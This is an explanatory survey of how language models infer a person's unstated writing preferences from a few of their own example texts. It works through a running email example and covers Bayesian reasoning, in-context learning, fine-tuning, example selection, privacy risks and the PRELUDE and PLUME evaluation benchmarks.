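# Inferring a person's stated preferences from a few of their own examples in personalised text generation

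## The task and the ideas it rests on

Personalised text generation means having a language model, a program that produces text, write for a particular person in the way they want. The text might be an email, an article summary, a product review or a blog post. Without information about the person, a model writes fluently but rather impersonally, and the person has to rewrite the result or accept it. People can try to describe what they want. They can also give the model a few texts they have already written, which it must use as examples when writing a new one on a different subject.

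A person may have a preference that could be stated in a short sentence, such as "keep emails under 80 words", but never state it. The model receives only a few texts that fit the preference and also have many other things in common, so it has to infer which shared features reflect what the person wants.

### The formal task

An example is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a writing task xᵢ, such as "tell Tom the report will be late", and the text yᵢ that the person wrote for it, or edited until satisfied. Given examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a new task x, the system must produce a text ŷ that completes x and meets the person's preferences. *PrefReward* (2026) writes this as ŷ = M(x, H), where M is the language model and H is the person's collection of pairs.

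The formula sets no limit on n, the size of H, but in practice it is usually under ten. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed their method for fewer than ten examples, and the 16 people in their user study gave four each. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of the text to produce. The summary fixed the content, so the model only had to match the person's style.

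A stated preference is a preference put into words, either by the person or by a system that infers it. Most have several separable parts, called components, such as "no greeting" and "under 80 words". *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) uses separate notation for the preferences a person actually has, which shape the examples, and the description a system infers from those examples. The description is a guess and can be wrong even when it fits every example.

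Any such inference assumes that the person writes in line with their own preferences. Shaikh and colleagues make this explicit by supposing a reward r(x, y) that measures how well text y suits the person for task x, and treating the examples as coming from a writer who gets the highest reward on average. The assumption fails when someone types in a hurry or has habits they don't care about. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, adopt a definition of personal style as a selection of language habits, which covers more than preference does. A person may use commas in a recognisable way and still be happy for a model to place them differently.

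### Why people give examples

People often don't have a preference ready to type, even when it would fit in a sentence. *DimSteer* (2026) draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people frequently form preferences on the spot, from the options in front of them. A writer may not know in advance that they want a message to be less deferential, but recognise this as soon as they see the choice. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes how people who do try to write out their preferences adjust their instructions by trial and error, and have the most trouble with tone and style.

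Shaikh and colleagues ran a small test of this with GPT-4. Participants wrote and revised their own instructions for the model, then compared the resulting emails blind with emails from other methods. Emails generated from their instructions won 46.9% of comparisons, those from GPT-4 with the four examples in its input won 51.6%, and those from GPT-4 with neither won 27.3%. Many participants were doctoral students with practice at instructing models, so their instructions were probably better than most people's. The gap between instructions and examples is small, though, so both seem to have helped a lot, and careful wording seems to have given no advantage over four emails.

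*Drift* (2025) reports a weaker result for preferences described in words. GPT-4 Turbo read people's descriptions of themselves and of what they wanted from a language model, then predicted which responses each person preferred. It was right about 57% of the time. That figure reflects both how thin the self-descriptions were and the limits of the model making the predictions, and *Drift* treats it as only suggestive.

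A much larger study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of a preference can be put into words. It compared models trained on real judgements, such as votes, prizes and acceptances, with models given only scores on written criteria and programmed checks. The criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These percentages describe preferences that groups share. They don't carry over to one person's emails, because the study's equation groups individual taste with noise in the leftover term. They do make it plausible that a description can capture most of what matters and still miss something.

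The other reason for giving examples is that a model told nothing about the person writes in its own default style. The emails GPT-4 wrote for Shaikh and colleagues' participants repeatedly used stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well", and when participants edited GPT-4's drafts into examples, they often changed nearly half the text. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes the same problem from the writer's side, with the model composing a polite, generic email that loses the writer's casualness and humour.

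Newer models still have this default style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction, using longer words, more varied vocabulary, fewer contractions and less "I". Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't alter their direction. Researchers disagree about where the default comes from. Shaikh and colleagues attribute it to the later training that makes models follow instructions and please raters, while Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute it to the initial training on huge amounts of text.

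### Four emails

Suppose Maya gives a model these four emails. She knows Tom and Ana well, has never met the supplier, and barely knows the head of the other department.

| Task | What Maya wrote | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell Tom the report will be late | The quarterly report will reach you on Thursday, not Tuesday. Two of the regional totals were wrong and I had to redo them. The spreadsheet and I are no longer on speaking terms. If you need the headline figures sooner, I can send them tomorrow morning. Cheers | 47 |
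| Ask a supplier for a price | We need 40 folding chairs for a public meeting on 12 March. Could you send a price that includes delivery on the morning and collection the same evening? The hall has no lift, and the room is on the first floor. Cheers | 42 |
| Move lunch with Ana | I can't make lunch on Friday. My dentist has found something to get excited about. Could we do Monday at one instead, same place? Cheers | 25 |
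| Send minutes to the head of another department | I attach the minutes of Monday's planning meeting. Please check the second item, where I recorded your team's deadline as 30 April. One person remembered it as the end of May. If I have it wrong, send me the right date by Wednesday and I will correct the file before it goes to the board. Cheers | 56 |

Maya wants her emails to have no greeting, stay under 80 words, end with "Cheers", and include jokes only when she knows the recipient well. The model receives four of her emails but not this description, and other descriptions fit the emails just as well.

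| Component | Maya's preference | Also fits all four emails | A new email that could tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | No greeting | Start with the main point, with no greeting or small talk | A note to an old friend after a long silence |
| Length | Under 80 words | Under 60 words; or at most four sentences before the sign-off | One with 70 words' worth of things to say |
| Ending | Always "Cheers" | "Cheers" unless the matter is serious | A formal complaint to a landlord |
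| Jokes | Only with people she knows well | Only when letting someone down; or whenever one occurs to her | An apology to a stranger |

Taking one reading from each row gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 complete descriptions, all consistent with everything Maya supplied. This count excludes features the emails share by coincidence. For instance, all four mention a specific day, but Maya has no preference about that.

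Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. The probability of a description d after seeing the examples is proportional to P(d) × P(y₁ | x₁, d) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, d), where P(d) is the prior, or how plausible the description was beforehand, and each later factor is how probable d makes one of the emails. "Joke with friends" and "joke when letting someone down" make the four emails about equally probable, so the prior alone decides between them. On length, the examples favour the wrong limit. If Maya were equally likely to write any length up to her limit, these four emails would favour "under 60" over the true "under 80" by (79/59)⁴, or roughly 3 to 1, only because she hasn't yet needed to write a longer email.

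Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) show in *Instruction Induction* that a single example can fit more than one task. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the answer is "The, too, hot", the task could be to list the words containing a T or the words of three letters. Five examples were usually enough to identify the task in their set of 24, most of which were simple, such as forming plurals. They expected more complicated descriptions to need more examples, and Maya's description already combines four rules, one of which applies only to some recipients.

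Where the examples leave a preference unclear, the model relies on its own tendencies, usually called *inductive biases*. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) measures these by giving models examples in which two features predict the answer equally well, then testing them on cases where the two features disagree. A few examples are enough if the model's bias matches what the person meant. If it doesn't, more examples won't help as long as both features still predict the answer equally well.

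A feature's absence from the examples is also ambiguous. None of Maya's emails contains an exclamation mark, but she may dislike them or may just have had no use for one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a similar problem for a robot, which cannot tell from a person's demonstrations whether distance from a laptop was unimportant or whether the demonstrations failed to convey how to treat it. A system can also mistake an accident for a preference. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) built a grid game in which players collect objects of colours and shapes they like, but also pick up neutral objects that lie on the shortest path. A list of the collected objects doesn't show which ones the player liked. They therefore keep only inferred components that several examples support. This would discard a rule drawn from the dentist example but keep "name a particular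 day".

### How a language model writes and learns

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and computes new probabilities, and "the" rises to 0.77. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

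The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and everything the model writes depends on it. If the prompt asks only for an email to a supplier, the model will probably assign most of the probability for the first word to "Dear" or "Hello". Personalising the model for Maya means shifting that probability towards openings like "We need", and doing the same for every later word.

A neural network produces the probabilities. It is a large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. The first stage, pretraining, repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the actual next word in a very large body of text. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to produce the responses that people prefer.

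Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of each yᵢ given its xᵢ by lowering the loss −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ). Changing every weight for every person would take a lot of computation and storage, so most personalisation work trains an adapter, usually LoRA. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes LoRA as keeping the original d × k weight matrix W frozen and training two smaller matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), with r much smaller than d or k. Their product is added to W to give W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the almost 17 million in W.

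Training on little data always risks overfitting. Training lowers the loss by making Maya's four emails more probable under the model. Past some point, the model does this by learning to reproduce details such as the folding chairs and dentists. Its emails on other subjects then get worse, even though the loss is still falling.

### Where the learned preference is kept

A system can use Maya's emails without changing its weights by putting all four in the prompt before each new task, which is called in-context learning. Gröner and Chiou (2026) point out in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* that no step in this procedure puts the preference into words. Maya can look at the emails she supplied but not at what the model inferred from them.

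A system can also write a preference description, a written account of what Maya prefers, and give it to the model as an instruction. Honovich and colleagues define the goal as a single instruction that yields yᵢ when followed on each xᵢ. PROSE, a method from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' 2025 paper, repeatedly revises such a description by checking it against the person's own writing. The description still reaches the model through the prompt, but Maya can read it and strike out a wrong line. The description's wording matters a great deal. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, GPT-4o correctly noted that a participant had "shortened the summary significantly" but recorded no lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter.

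The preference can also be stored in the model's weights, usually in an adapter specific to Maya. New prompts then don't need to include her emails or a description of the preference. However, Maya can't read or correct what is stored, and the model may overfit.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of teaching a computer by showing it an example is about fifty years old. In 1975 David Smith wrote Pygmalion, the first system for what became known as programming by demonstration, and Halbert's doctoral thesis, *Programming by Example* (1984), was on the same approach. The motive was much the same as it is now. In his introduction to *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection on the subject, Cypher observed that people with personal computers were left with generic programs written by distant programmers, who could not know, say, that your English teacher wants book titles underlined. Settings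 menus covered only the needs a designer had foreseen.

Macro recorders, which replay a user's keystrokes, failed because they were "too literal", a problem similar to overfitting. A macro recorded while someone selected cells A1 to A15 would select the same cells the next month, even though a new employee's sales had extended the list to A16. Programming by demonstration tried to recover the rule behind the action, such as "every row above the total". In the same book, Kay thought this was the hard part, because people's intentions vary so widely that a system could recognise only the simplest of them without severe restrictions on the context.

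Researchers in robotics and machine learning have studied this problem as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains the system to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Supervised fine-tuning on a person's texts is behavioural cloning for language models. Other methods try to infer the reward the expert was pursuing, so that the system can act well in situations the expert didn't demonstrate. Shaikh and colleagues derived DITTO from this second approach. It trains a model to favour the person's examples over its own drafts.

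For some years, the obstacle to training on one person's texts seemed to be that there were too few of them. Shaikh and colleagues (2024) put the usual requirement for fine-tuning at about a thousand samples, far more than anyone would write for the purpose, and Wang and colleagues (2025) left fine-tuning out of their study partly because ordinary users supply too little text. Work from 2026 suggests that far fewer examples can sometimes be enough, though quantity still matters. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) tested fine-tuning an adapter for each person on eight examples, in just two training steps. With a small Gemma 3 model and the smaller of two adapter sizes, 60% of people got better results than from one adapter shared by everybody, compared with 37% when the examples went into the prompt instead. With the larger adapter,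 the figures were 56% for fine-tuning and 61% for prompting. The average gains from fine-tuning were slight in both cases. *Aplaud* (2026) cut each person's training data to a tenth, and accuracy on one test set fell from 0.684 to 0.633, below the 0.652 of a non-personalised adapter.

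## Gathering examples: what kind, how many and which ones

None of Maya's four emails has a greeting, and all four name a particular day. She cares about leaving out the greeting but not about naming a day. Whether four emails are enough to tell which habit matters to her depends mostly on how often other people's emails have the same features.

### What four examples can establish

Suppose one person in ten wants emails without greetings, so the prior probability that Maya does is 0.1. If she does, 95% of her emails will lack one, allowing for the odd lapse. If she doesn't, 30% will lack one anyway, because people often skip the greeting in a quick message. These numbers are stipulated, and real ones would vary with the kind of email. After four emails out of four, the probability that Maya has the preference is

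(0.1 × 0.95⁴) / (0.1 × 0.95⁴ + 0.9 × 0.3⁴) ≈ 0.92.

Now consider a preference for naming a day, with the same prior and the same 95%. Emails about deadlines and meetings nearly always name a day, so suppose 90% would do so even if the writer had no such preference. The second term in the denominator becomes 0.9 × 0.9⁴. Even when all four emails name a day, the posterior probability is only about 0.12, compared with a prior of 0.1.

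Each email without a greeting multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. Each email that names a day multiplies them by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06.

| Emails, all showing the habit | Probability of a preference if 30% of anyone's texts show the habit | Probability if 90% do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 7 | over 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.16 |

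Reaching 0.92 would take about 85 emails in a row that all name a day. So a few examples can be enough for a system to infer a distinctive habit, but not a common one.

Missing a common habit often matters little, because a model that writes like most people will show the habit anyway. It matters more when the model's default style differs from most people's. For example, the three models in van Nuenen's study removed contractions from the stories they rewrote. Four emails full of contractions provide almost no information about Maya in particular, because so many people use them, but a model with that default would still take them out. A better prior, based on how people write, would address this more effectively than more examples from Maya.

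Consistency matters too: if one of the four emails had opened with "Hi Tom", the calculated probability of a no-greeting preference would be 0.20 instead of 0.92. The calculation also assumes that the emails are independent. Four messages to the same colleague on the same afternoon might all lack a greeting for the same reason, and would then be weaker evidence than four independent emails.

Some evidence suggests that consistency matters in practice. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models three Amazon reviews by one author and asked for a new review in the same style, repeating this for 100 authors. Across models, the best predictor of a close imitation was how similar the author's own reviews were to each other. How much the author differed from other reviewers did not reliably predict success. This second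 result doesn't necessarily contradict the calculation, because the models had to reproduce each style as well as infer it, and a model may notice an odd habit without managing to copy it. The first result may partly reflect the method, since the same software measured both the consistency of the reviews and the closeness of the imitations. Shaikh and colleagues found something similar with a different measure. They had a language model rate how consistent each author's examples were, and the rating correlated moderately (0.42) with how far DITTO, their training method, outperformed putting the examples in the prompt.

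### Fresh writing, edits and choices

Maya could also provide examples by editing a model's drafts until they suit her or by picking the better of two drafts. Both take less effort than writing from scratch, but they give different evidence about her preferences.

An edit can be more informative than a fresh email, because it also shows what the person rejected. Suppose a draft opens with "Dear Tom" and Maya deletes it. Perhaps 95% of people who want no greeting would do that, and 5% of everyone else. A single deletion then raises the probability that she wants no greeting from 0.1 to 0.68. In the table, two fresh emails raise it by less. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) combines three ways to use an edit in training: as a preference for the new text over the old, as a model answer to imitate, and as a cost. The first and third require the original draft, so it's worth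 keeping both versions.

What people leave unchanged when they edit a draft is much weaker evidence of their preferences than what they change. In Shaikh and colleagues' user study, participants saw a GPT-4 draft for each email, which they could edit or ignore. One discarded a draft about the film *Inception* and wrote a different email about *Tenet*. Another, writing to a faculty member about a mentorship programme, rewrote most of the body but kept GPT-4's subject line word for word. That participant may have liked the subject line, but it's at least as likely that they kept it because it was already there and good enough.

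Baumler and colleagues measured this anchoring directly. They had 81 people edit drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology, and write other texts unaided. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style by about half a standard deviation. The edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the person's unaided writing, with a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled their own editor's unaided writing. A system that treated such edits as pure examples of each person's style would therefore also learn a good deal of the model's style, and would learn similar styles for everyone.

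The participants didn't seem to notice, and on average they rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may miss traces of the model's style that they would dislike if someone pointed them out. Or the software may measure features that people don't care about, in which case the edited text already meets their preferences. The study doesn't show which is right, and it may overstate the gap, because the edited and unaided texts were for different tasks.

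Many edits also have nothing to do with style. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited texts. One edit replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", and a system would be wrong to treat this as a preference about wording. Changing "assistance" to "help", however, probably does reflect taste. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which deals with edits to clinical documentation, also cautions against treating every clinician's edit as correct. It notes that an earlier study of learning from edits (Gao et al., 2024) used only simulated edits. A simulated editor makes the changes it is instructed to make, so its results may look better than those from people, who correct facts, get tired and stop early.

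Choosing between two drafts takes the least effort per answer, but each answer gives very little information. If both drafts open with "Hi Tom", Maya can't show by choosing one that she doesn't want that greeting. To test how much this matters, Shaikh and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on four emails with DITTO, and trained others on up to 500 labelled pairs of the model's own texts. When the pairs came from the original model, 500 labels gave no improvement. When they came from a copy that had already trained on the four emails, the labels helped, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500. The researchers attribute the first result to the original model's texts all being so far from the target style that preferring one to another conveyed almost nothing about it.

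One author wrote all four emails and labelled all 500 pairs, so the result covers only one person, who knew what the test was for. The unusual style of the emails probably helped too. In two of them, the author invited lab mates to eat ice cream, promising "EYE SCREAM" in one and marking the other very urgent. Few people write work emails like that, and by the calculation above, a rare style is the easiest kind to pick up from a few examples. Examples might have a smaller advantage for someone who writes more plainly. Still, four emails are so many fewer than 500 choices that examples seem the better place to start.

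Asking the user to choose between drafts is more useful later, when the system has narrowed down the possible preferences. If it can't tell whether Maya's limit is 60 words or 80, it can show her a 50-word and a 70-word version of the same email. Her choice is informative because the drafts differ only in length.

### How many examples

Shaikh and colleagues trained DITTO on one to seven emails or blog posts from each of ten writers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Compared with training on one example, the win rate was 5% higher with two, 11.9% higher with three and 15.4% higher with seven, so the last four examples together added less than the third alone. The researchers also varied the number of examples in GPT-4's prompt. More examples tended to help, but unevenly, and GPT-4's win rate against DITTO stayed well below 50%.

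Wang and colleagues gave three models from 2024 and 2025 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 samples of a person's writing, and their four measures of style barely changed between 2 and 10. Having some examples did help. In their main test, software that identifies a text's author ranked the right person in its top five for 29% of the emails GPT-4o wrote without examples and 60% of those it wrote with five. Most of the benefit of prompting with examples therefore seems to come from the first few.

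The table of probabilities suggests one reason. For a distinctive habit, the probability rises from 0.26 to 0.92 in four examples, which leaves little room for improvement, while for a common habit it has barely changed by the tenth. Even a system that drew perfect inferences would therefore improve quickly and then level off.

But results can level off before a model has learned everything. In Wang and colleagues' tests with blogs, software that checks whether two texts have the same author accepted only about 19% of the texts that models wrote from five examples, and more examples didn't help much. The limit was probably the models' ability to notice or reproduce what was in the examples, which later models or other methods could improve.

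The total also doesn't show how many examples bear on each component. Maya jokes only with people she knows well, and two of her four emails are to such people. If joking is as distinctive as skipping a greeting, the probability after two examples is 0.53. A fifth email to Tom would provide useful evidence for the joke rule but almost none for the greeting rule, which the first four have nearly established. After the first three or four examples, the value of another depends on whether it covers a situation that the others don't.

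### Which examples to use

A system can use all of a person's emails when there are only four, but it has to select from years of sent mail. The obvious approach is to pick the emails most relevant to the new task. Two studies have conflicting results on whether this works.

Wang and colleagues compared five random samples of a person's writing with five on the same topic as the text to be written. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over three models. Attribution is the share of texts for which the target author is among the software's top five guesses, and verification is the share that pass the same-author check. Style match is the share whose measurable features, such as word categories and sentence patterns, are closer to the target author's than to anyone else's. The last column is the share that an AI detector classifies as human.

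| Kind of writing | Attribution, random → same topic | Verification | Style match | Taken for human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 90 → 81 | 96 → 92 | 60 → 61 | 9 → 10 |
| Emails | 69 → 36 | 95 → 81 | 72 → 70 | 37 → 40 |
| Forums | 35 → 17 | 68 → 53 | 72 → 69 | 11 → 13 |
| Blogs | 44 → 22 | 19 → 10 | 83 → 83 | 9 → 9 |

Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, found the opposite. They had three newer models write research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, giving them either the four most relevant texts from a person's history or four random ones. They then used three measures of how many words and phrases the output shared with what the person had actually written. Relevant examples did better in all 27 comparisons.

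The difference in measures explains much of this. An old review of a similar product is likely to share words with the new one, so a model that borrows from it will match more of the real text's words even if it has learned nothing about style. The tasks made such borrowing especially useful. For Reddit posts, the models received a summary averaging 28 tokens and had to match posts averaging 263, so relevant examples could supply missing content. Wang and colleagues gave their models a fuller summary of the target text, which left less for the examples to add.

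Subject matter may also distort the results on the other side. Wang and colleagues note that their attribution software uses topic as well as style, so random examples could make the author easier to recognise by bringing in names and phrases from the person's other subjects. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that same-topic examples show too little of the person's stylistic range. The other measures suggest, however, that the models still learned something from same-topic examples. The detector classified 40% of the models' emails as human writing when they had same-topic examples, slightly more than with random ones, and under 3% when they had no examples. The style match was also about the same with same-topic examples as with random ones.

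The measures don't explain everything, though. In Patel and colleagues' study, a language model also judged style, and it rated relevant examples higher in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 0.11 on a five-point scale. This judge was given the person's real text, so, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, its style scores partly reflect similar content. The detailed scores are consistent with that, since the average gain was 0.14 for word choice and only 0.05 for formatting, which has less to do with the subject. But sentence structure gained 0.11, which is harder to attribute to borrowed words. People may well write slightly differently about different subjects, and relevant examples would capture that.

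Neither study used the other's measures, so the conflict isn't fully settled. The evidence suggests that choosing relevant examples helps mainly with content and has a small effect on style, which may be good or bad depending on the task. Maya already specifies in her instructions what each email should contain, so there is little reason to choose her examples by topic. Choosing examples about as long as the new text isn't a safe rule either. In Wang and colleagues' test, it raised attribution of emails from 69% to 71% but cut the style match from 72% to 61%.

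A system that asks Maya for new examples has more control over what it gets than one that searches her old mail. It can request emails that would help it choose between the remaining interpretations of her preferences, such as an apology to a stranger. Choosing examples this way may conflict with the finding that consistent examples are easier to imitate. Four jokey emails to friends would be very consistent, and the model might imitate them well but also learn to joke with everyone.

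### Preferences that vary by occasion or change

Wang and colleagues assume that a person's everyday style is fairly stable, and they test this only within one genre at a time, so emails serve as examples for other emails. Even within a genre, people aren't entirely consistent. Patel and colleagues had a model describe a person's style from four texts, then compared the description with a fifth. One researcher's first four abstracts had no personal pronouns, so the description said to avoid them, but the fifth used "we propose". A reviewer's fifth text left out the star rating that the description had called a trademark. Neither person had necessarily changed their mind, because the model had treated patterns in four texts as rules that the writers had never agreed to.

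One response is to learn a separate style for each kind of occasion. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) groups a person's past prompts by their wording and derives a style for each group, along with a general one, as steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity as it writes. This makes sense for someone with hundreds of texts, whose formal emails and forum posts may have little in common. Splitting four emails into two groups leaves two in each, and the probability for a distinctive habit falls back from 0.92 to 0.53. It's usually better to keep the examples together and record who each one was for, so the model can connect the jokes with the recipients.

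Change over time is harder to handle, because a new preference looks at first like an exception to the old one. If Maya starts greeting people after moving to a more formal company, her first email with a greeting will contradict four earlier ones. A system that ignores dates might discount that email as a lapse, or lower its confidence in a preference that was clear before the move. Dates help, but they can't show whether the change is temporary.

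Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiling to Synthesis*, built a test around this distinction. Their simulated users have lasting traits, such as personality, as well as temporary states and roles that may contradict their earlier behaviour. In one example, someone who likes spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out and asks for dinner. An assistant may recall the operation when asked about it and still order something spicy. The test scores models on tasks where they must apply such evidence without a reminder, and GPT-5.1 averaged 69.2 out of 100. The users and their histories are artificial, and the relevant evidence is buried in long conversations, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would work from four emails. But a model could make the same mistake with writing. A week of terse emails before a deadline may show how Maya writes under pressure, and she may not want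 every later email to sound like that.

### Consent and privacy

Examples of someone's writing are personal data, and removing the name doesn't necessarily make them anonymous, because the style can identify the writer. Patel and colleagues argue that descriptions inferred from the examples need the same care, since they may list a person's signature phrases and sign-offs. Agreeing to share four emails so that a model can draft a fifth doesn't imply consent for a company to keep a description of how the person writes.

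Emails also contain information about other people. Maya can consent to the use of her own words, but Ana and the supplier haven't consented. Baumler and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants to invent the details in their texts, but a wedding vow about a made-up couple may not sound like one the participant would read out.

Material from the examples can also reappear in new texts. In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro copied 743 sentences exactly from the sample reviews. When a second prompt strongly instructed it not to copy, it still copied 690. For comparison, two sets of reviews by the same people had 58 exact matches. The other five models copied far less. Copying is mostly a nuisance in a product review, but a sentence from a private email could end up in a message to a stranger. A system can reduce the risk by removing names and private details from the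 examples before using them, and by checking each new text for long matches with the examples.

The method also works without the writer's cooperation. Gupta and Ishihara simulated an impersonator with a few public texts and no technical skill. By their measure, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, partly through copying, and none of the other models exceeded 2.5%. Those rates are low, but the test used one simple approach and models available in January 2026. Better methods for learning a style from a few examples will also help impersonators, so a service that imitates style this way should check that the person supplying the examples wrote them or has the writer's permission.

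## Measuring whether the preference was learned

Suppose a system reads Maya's four emails and infers that she wants no greeting, fewer than 60 words, "Cheers" at the end, and a joke whenever one comes to mind. It is right about the greeting and "Cheers" but wrong about the length and the jokes. The system then writes Tom a 40-word email that has no greeting, contains a joke and ends with "Cheers". Maya has nothing to correct in this email, and the mistakes will only show when she has more to say or is writing to a stranger.

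A correct description of a user's preferences doesn't guarantee texts that follow them, so testing the inferred description can give a different result from testing the texts. In IBA-Bench, Song and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of implicit and changing preferences, every model they compared was better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at carrying out tasks in line with them.

In-context learning produces no description of the preference, so only its texts can be tested. In the 2025 experiments by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, it scored 0 out of 4 for its description but 1.37 for its texts, on a scale from −2 to 2. Models given the true preference scored 1.83 for their texts, and models given no information about the user scored −1.00. In-context learning had picked up most of the preference, so its 0 reflects only the missing description.

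### Edit distance and PRELUDE

Testing a description requires knowing the true preference, so the main benchmarks use invented users. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such benchmark, PRELUDE, which runs for 200 rounds. In each round, a model drafts a summary of a document or an email based on notes, and GPT-4 plays a user who edits the draft. The user has a different preference for each kind of document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" for Wikipedia pages, and the model isn't told which kind it has.

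GPT-4 first checks whether the draft meets the preference, and edits it only if it does not. Gao and colleagues added this step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including satisfactory ones.

The score for each round is the edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the edited version. For summaries, the total was 48,269 (about 241 tokens per summary) for a model that learned nothing and 6,573 (about 33 per summary) for a model with the true preference, so the edit distance does depend on knowing the preference. It also did in a very small check with three people, who edited a mixed set of drafts to fit preferences they had been shown. They changed about half as much when the model had the true preference as when it had inferred one with CIPHER, Gao and colleagues' own method.

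PRELUDE scores preference descriptions separately with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts using a neural network's representations of their words. A description counts as correct if it is closer to the true preference than to the user's preferences for other kinds of document. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

Edit distance approximates how much editing the user still has to do, but two texts can follow the same preference and share few words. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise an article on hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a single sentence. The edit distance between the two haikus was 17 tokens, while the distance between one of them and the sentence was only 16.

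The editing itself causes other problems. A draft that the user accepts counts as needing no edits, whether it meets all of the preference or only most of it. The user can also leave the model's mistakes in place. In another hot dog example, the model wrongly used a question-and-answer format for a simulated user who wanted a style suited to young children. The user made the wording more childlike but kept the questions. This resembles the anchoring that Baumler and colleagues found in people.

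Some of PRELUDE's preferences also leave little room for improvement. Four of the five summary preferences include being short, brief or concise, and some of the email preferences, such as "clear", describe what models do anyway.

### Component scores and PLUME

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues designed a replacement, PLUME, which keeps the same two tasks but has the user and the model write separately. GPT-4o plays the user. Each preference has four components, chosen because models don't normally follow them. One email user, for example, wants blatant sarcasm, hyperbole, an informal tone and the third person.

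A judge, again GPT-4o, scores the model's text on each component from −2 ("clearly contradicts") to +2 ("clearly exhibits"). The text's overall score is the average of these component scores. The judge also rates how similar the inferred description is to the true one, from 0 to 4.

To compare the two benchmarks, the researchers gave models different selections of the true preference's components and had them write texts from these. A model that knows more of the preference should write texts that fit it better, so the description score and the text score should correlate strongly. The correlation was −0.43 with PRELUDE's measures (−1 is ideal, because a lower edit distance is better) and 0.73 with PLUME's (1 is ideal).

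| Pair of measures | PRELUDE's tasks | PRELUDE's tasks without editing | PLUME's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description accuracy and edit distance | −0.43 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Description similarity and component score | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The new measures account for only part of the improvement. On PRELUDE's original tasks, they did no better than the old ones. They did better when the user wrote independently, which made edit distance almost useless. The correlation rose to 0.73 only with PLUME's new preferences.

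The correlation of 0.73 may also make the measure look better than it is. Description length alone predicted the component scores almost as well, with a correlation of 0.71. Every description in this test was a selection from the true one, so longer descriptions were usually more complete. A system that infers preferences from examples can also write a long description that is wrong, but this test included none of those.

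The judge isn't perfectly accurate either. When it compared the true preference with itself, it gave an average score of 3.87 out of 4. The error is small, but PLUME's preferences are unusually easy to recognise. A judge that can spot a summary "in the style of old timey radio" might be less reliable about whether an email is slightly too deferential. However, in a check with 16 people on four of the preference sets, their choices matched the automatic scores on which methods were better.

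### Scoring one draft by hand

Suppose Maya's public meeting has moved, and a model drafts this email to the supplier, whom she has never met:

> Hello, the public meeting has moved from 12 March to 19 March. Could you bring the 40 chairs that morning instead? The hall still has no lift, so your team can skip the gym that day. Please let me know if the price changes. Cheers

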